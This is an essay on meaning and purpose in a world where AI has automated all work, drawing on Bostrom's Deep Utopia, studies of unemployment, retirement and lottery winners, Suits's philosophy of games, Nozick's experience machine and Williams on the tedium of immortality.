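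For that period he recommends a leisure culture, where schools teach children to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation instead of preparing them for jobs. People have not chosen much leisure so far. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would be four to eight times richer and work about 15 hours a week. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom estimates that people work perhaps 25 percent less than in 1930. They used most of the gain to consume more, much of it to keep up with the neighbours. Full automation would remove the choice between work and leisure, since hardly anybody would pay for human work.

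### People who already live without work

Unemployed people are the most obvious group to study, and many of them are unhappy. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before. They were also very poor, which could explain their apathy. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) followed thousands of Germans for several years and found that losing a job lowered people's satisfaction with life far more than the lost income could explain.

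Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. They still had no work, and their days can hardly have changed. The main difference was that nobody expected them to have a job any more. Much of the misery of unemployment therefore seems to come from falling short of other people's expectations, and people in a world without jobs would not be expected to work.

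Retirement has mixed effects on people. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore (2018) found that American men's death rate rises by about 2 percent at 62, when they can first claim Social Security retirement benefits and many stop work. Other economists have found that retirement makes people healthier and more satisfied.

People who receive unearned money mostly keep working. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish lottery winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1 percent of the prize. A later study found that winners of large prizes remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade afterwards. In an American experiment published in 2024, a thousand people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group.

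All of these people lived in a world where human work was still necessary. The pensioners could look back on a career, the lottery winners could keep a job that somebody needed done, and $1,000 a month was too little to live on. The results suggest that adults can live well without a job when the people around them approve, but they are much weaker evidence about children who grow up knowing that nobody will ever need their work. Agatonović (2025) notes that people have traditionally realised themselves through work, and these children would have to find another way. There is no direct evidence about deep redundancy, because nobody has experienced it yet.

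### Five answers, tried on one parent

According to Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*, Bostrom offers what he calls five rings of defence against deep redundancy. Parenting is a hard test for them. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* describes it as a task that most people would think reserved for humans. Bostrom writes that a superintelligent AI could build "a perfect parent substitute", and that you might then be slightly harming your child "whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting".

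Suppose that a mother is teaching her son to read, and a machine would teach him in half the time and with fewer tears.

Bostrom's first answer is pleasure. The mother could hand over the teaching and have her brain adjusted so that she felt as happy as parents do at their proudest moments. He thinks people dismiss this too quickly because they picture drug addicts, and many would change their minds if they tried it. The adjustment would stop her feeling useless. But the boy still wouldn't need her as a teacher, and she could have the same happiness without having a son.

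His second answer, "experience texture", gives the pleasure an object, such as beauty, truth or goodness. The mother watches her son read his first sentence, and with an enhanced mind she understands exactly what he has worked out. Many grandparents already enjoy children like this without teaching them anything. According to Hammerton, Bostrom uses this kind of appreciation to answer the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love the good things that already exist. Because this mother wanted to help her son, appreciation may not be enough for her.

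The third answer is that people could do things for their own sake. A mother could read stories with her son in the evening because they enjoy it, after a machine has taught him in the morning. This works well as long as the stories don't replace better lessons.

The fourth answer is artificial purpose, in which people set themselves a goal and rule out the easy ways of reaching it. Golfers, for example, agree not to carry the ball to the hole. The mother could decide to teach her son to read by his sixth birthday without any machine. This would be unfair to him, because her restriction would slow down his education, whereas a golfer's restrictions harm nobody else. She would do better to choose a goal that affects only her, such as learning the piano by practising.

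The fifth answer relies on tradition and ties to other people. Some things count only if a particular person does them. If the boy wants his mother to teach him, no machine can satisfy that wish, however well it teaches. A brilliant wedding speech might disappoint a couple if they learned that their friend had let an AI write it. Bostrom told Bi that even if a robot secretly replaced a parent and nobody noticed, people who care about truth in relationships could think something had been lost.

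This is his strongest answer, because the mother's purpose comes from somebody else and she didn't have to invent it. But it depends on what the boy wants, and a boy who has been looked after by a machine since birth might prefer the machine.

Friends could also create purposes for one another. In *Book Review*, a review of *Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander describes a scheme in which one person pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, which gives the friend a reason to climb it. He finds this a little gimmicky, and that seems right, since the climber could help more by persuading the other person to drop the pledge.

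Bostrom thinks great pleasure and beauty might make up for a shortage of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh them against meaning, so nobody can tell whether the mother has gained or lost overall.

### Games as the ideal life

Bernard Suits had already defended artificial purpose in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose main character is the insect from Aesop's fable that played all summer while the ant worked. New Statesman (2019) describes his utopia as a place where people can instantly have anything they want, including complete scientific understanding.

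Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good*, set out Suits's definition of a game. Players try to reach a goal, such as getting a ball into a hole, under rules that forbid the most efficient means, and they accept those rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing, since he would use the machine if he could. In Suits's utopia everyone can have the machine, so anyone who still harvests by hand is playing a game, as is anyone who builds houses or does science. Suits concluded that games are the highest good, because in ideal conditions people would spend their lives on them.

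Games would not become the best part of life just because other activities had disappeared, and friendship and love would remain in utopia too. Thomas Hurka rejects the claim that games are the best part of life but defends a weaker one, that they are good because difficult achievements are good in themselves. He illustrates this with a deliberately artificial scoring system, in which each goal you reach earns one point, plus one for every smaller goal you achieved as a means to it. Building a house in two stages, each made up of two jobs, scores 17, while getting the same house with a single request scores 3.

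John Tasioulas replies that an achievement has to come from doing something that was worth doing anyway, which in games is usually play. *Games and the Good Life* argues that both views are partly right. On either view, games would provide only some of what people now value in their work. For example, a doctor who finds a difficult cure meets a challenge and also saves lives. In utopia she could still take on the challenge, but she wouldn't save any lives by doing so because machines would already have saved them.

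Suits himself doubted that people would be satisfied. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, quotes the end of his story, in which the utopians decide that lives spent on mere games are "scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves that people make better houses than computers do, then pass a law against the computers, and carpentry soon becomes a serious job again.

Bostrom briefly mentions a less drastic version, in which machines won't help people in certain zones. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would die. Alexander likes this idea best, but asks what should happen if the dying climber shouts that he has changed his mind. He suggests a safe word, and adds that arguing over such rules could itself give people something meaningful to do. Politics might therefore be one of the last serious occupations, provided that humans still made the decisions.

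John Danaher is closer to Suits. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he argues that paid work is bad for many people and that we should welcome its end, but that machines could make us passive if they also took over thinking and choosing in the rest of life. He compares a "cyborg utopia", in which people merge with machines to stay useful, with a "virtual utopia", in which they stop trying to be useful and devote themselves to games and other pursuits with low stakes. He prefers the second, partly because cyborgs might never escape the competition of working life. A village chess club, with real friendships and real skill, would count as "virtual" in his sense, which doesn't require a headset. The virtual utopia would also be easier to sustain if merging only delays machines overtaking people. But its inhabitants would have to be content, as Suits's utopians were not, with activities they knew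 to be inconsequential.

### Chess, Go and mathematics

Chess shows that people can enjoy an activity long after machines surpass them at it. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered accounts in 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue beat the world champion. Many of those accounts are inactive, and the COVID-19 pandemic and a television series had brought in new players, but many people were still playing chess.

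Go players' reactions have varied more. Lee Sedol, who lost to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later, saying that even if he became the best player, there was an entity he could not defeat. Other professionals learned from the machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined millions of moves from seven decades of professional games and found that after AlphaGo, human players made better decisions and tried more new ideas.

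These cases support the idea of artificial purpose, but both activities were games from the start. Chess champions never supplied anything people needed, so stronger computers couldn't take that role from them.

Alexander doubts that sport would survive a full understanding of the body. He thinks a weightlifting contest would be dull if a computer could predict from each lifter's genes and training exactly how much they would lift in two years. That may be true of the final, but people might still want to compete, since most runners in a big city marathon already enter knowing they won't win.

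Mathematics is a harder test, because mathematicians think they are finding something out. Christiano argued in November that AI had already begun to automate it. We can't learn much about a lasting loss of purpose from mathematicians' reaction so far, but there is a human precedent. In the 1970s William Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the subject and advised students to avoid it. He recalled this in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* and said the field had been far from exhausted. He argued that what mathematicians want is human understanding, and in his later work he tried harder to help others follow him. If he was right, mathematicians would still have plenty to do if an AI published proofs nobody understood. If the AI could also explain everything perfectly, they would be left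 to learn from it, and some would enjoy that.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) is the classic objection to living for pleasure. The imagined machine would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to write a great novel or make friends while you floated in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel. Hurka explains the refusal by saying that people in the machine would be out of touch with reality, because they would have false beliefs about where they are and would never achieve the things they seem to achieve.

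People may also refuse the machine for other reasons. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* points out that they may be afraid of handing themselves over to a machine they don't understand. They may also prefer whatever life they already have. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this second explanation by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, and to choose whether to leave. When the life outside was described as pleasant, or not described at all, roughly half chose to stay. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, also attributes the refusal to a preference for the status quo. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with less invasive offers and found that people were more willing to take a pill with similar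 effects.

These results weaken Nozick's argument without refuting it. Someone who cared only about experience would have no reason to leave a pleasant life for an unknown one, yet about half of De Brigard's students said they would. Some may just have been curious. But many people probably value contact with reality, though less than Nozick supposed.

The objection also applies to only part of Bostrom's utopia. The mother who watches her son learn to read has no false beliefs. If she took a drug that made her feel she had taught him herself, she would be much more like a person in the tank.

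### What would still be scarce

Machines that could make almost anything still couldn't give everybody the highest status. Bostrom imagines two billionaires who both want the world's biggest yacht. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds one of 210 metres, the first needs a longer one, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. Places at Oxford and Harvard are similarly scarce because much of their appeal is that most applicants don't get in.

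Particular places and original objects would stay scarce as well. A machine could make a copy of a Vermeer that no expert could tell from the original, but only about 35 originals survive. If everyone became 200 times as rich overnight, a house on a popular bay that cost ten years' income would still cost at least ten years' income, because the same people would be bidding for it. They might bid a larger share of their income, because they would have less else to spend it on.

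People may also go on paying for some services because a human provides them. Bostrom's examples are priests, prostitutes and politicians. This would restore some useful work. Each hour someone spends alone with a human teacher also takes an hour of the teacher's time, so on average people can't receive more individual attention than they give. If everybody wanted ten hours of it a week, people would have to provide ten hours a week on average.

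That demand would last only as long as people cared who or what they were dealing with. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, says it matters a lot to him that the people he talks to are conscious. One of his friends still prefers to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, but she doesn't feel that way about all her friends. Bostrom wonders whether children who grow up with artificial companions will see the preference for humans as a hang-up. Some of those companions may also be conscious, in which case Greenberg's reason for preferring humans wouldn't apply to them.

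### Whether a very long life would become tedious

If medicine made lives extremely long, people might tire even of good activities. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams discussed a woman in a play by Karel Čapek who has taken an elixir and been 42 years old for three centuries. She refuses to take any more because everything bores her. Williams argued that her boredom wasn't just bad luck, because if her character stays the same, everything that could interest her will eventually have happened. If her character keeps changing to suit new interests, the distant future belongs to someone whose concerns she doesn't share, so she has little reason to want it.

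John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures are repeatable, such as good food, music and prayer. Bostrom makes the same point about tea, suggesting that your 162,330th cup, drunk on your 200th birthday, may be worth no less than one you drank a century before. Some games would also take a very long time to exhaust. Chess has roughly 10^44 possible positions, and someone who looked at a new one every second for 1,400 years would see only about 44 billion.

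The other half of Williams's argument is weaker. Most 70-year-olds have few of the interests they had at seven, yet hardly anyone thinks a seven-year-old has no reason to grow up. If a person's character changed slowly enough that they could always understand who they would be a decade later, it could change a great deal without taking away their reason to go on living.

Bostrom says ignorance might become scarce if machines could answer any question, and he suggests saving some discoveries for later, as people save a rare champagne for a special occasion. Nobody has lived past 122, so all of this is guesswork. *A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom*, a forum post, warns that a small loss of welfare in each life would add up to an enormous one across a cosmic population. A small gain would add up in the same way, so the size of the population doesn't help predict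 which will happen.

### Changing what one wants

Bostrom's utopia is also "plastic", meaning that people could reshape their own minds. He calls this power "autopotency", according to *New Book Summary*. It would quickly cure Makropulos's boredom, but only by changing her. That makes Williams's question of whether the future person is still her more pressing.

If people could adjust what satisfies them, the usual test of a utopia, whether people would be satisfied there, would no longer be useful. They could be satisfied in any utopia, including one where they spend their lives sorting gravel by colour. They would have to decide which desires were worth having, with only their present desires to guide them.

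Some choices about which desires to remove look easy. A billionaire who envies his neighbour's yacht could remove the envy, which would be better for both of them than his buying a bigger yacht. But a mother could also remove her wish to help her son, and then she would have no problem left for Bostrom to solve. Many parents would regard that as a terrible loss beforehand, though none who went through with it would regret it.

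Boredom is unpleasant, but it prompts people to ask whether they should be doing something else. Suppose a man takes up sorting gravel and switches off his boredom so that he can concentrate. He may continue for 300 years, when he would otherwise probably have tired of it within a month and looked for something better. If sorting gravel was a mistake, he has removed the feeling most likely to make him notice.

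Boredom is an unreliable guide, however, since people get bored with good marriages and keep playing slot machines. Removing a painful feeling can also improve a person's judgement, as when treatment for depression lets someone see choices they had missed in their despair. The important question is whether the man can still recognise a better life when somebody describes it, and would then care enough to change. A treatment that removed only his discomfort might leave both abilities intact, but one that made him love gravel above everything else would not.

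The safest changes would be small and temporary. The man could have the treatment wear off every ten years, then decide whether to renew it while he was able to be bored. Gradual changes of this kind would fit Bostrom's advice to ask which trajectory is best instead of which final state is best. But each pause in treatment would be unpleasant, and a perfectly content man would have good reason to cancel it. He would need to make the pauses binding in advance or give someone else the power to enforce them.

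Over time, such changes might leave nobody much like the people Bostrom writes about. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* calls it a fantasy that humans would keep their core biology and desires if they could alter them, because they would want to change. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Hanson complains that Bostrom assumes values close to his own and says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. People who started with those desires might edit themselves in quite different ways, and each group could end up certain that it had chosen well.
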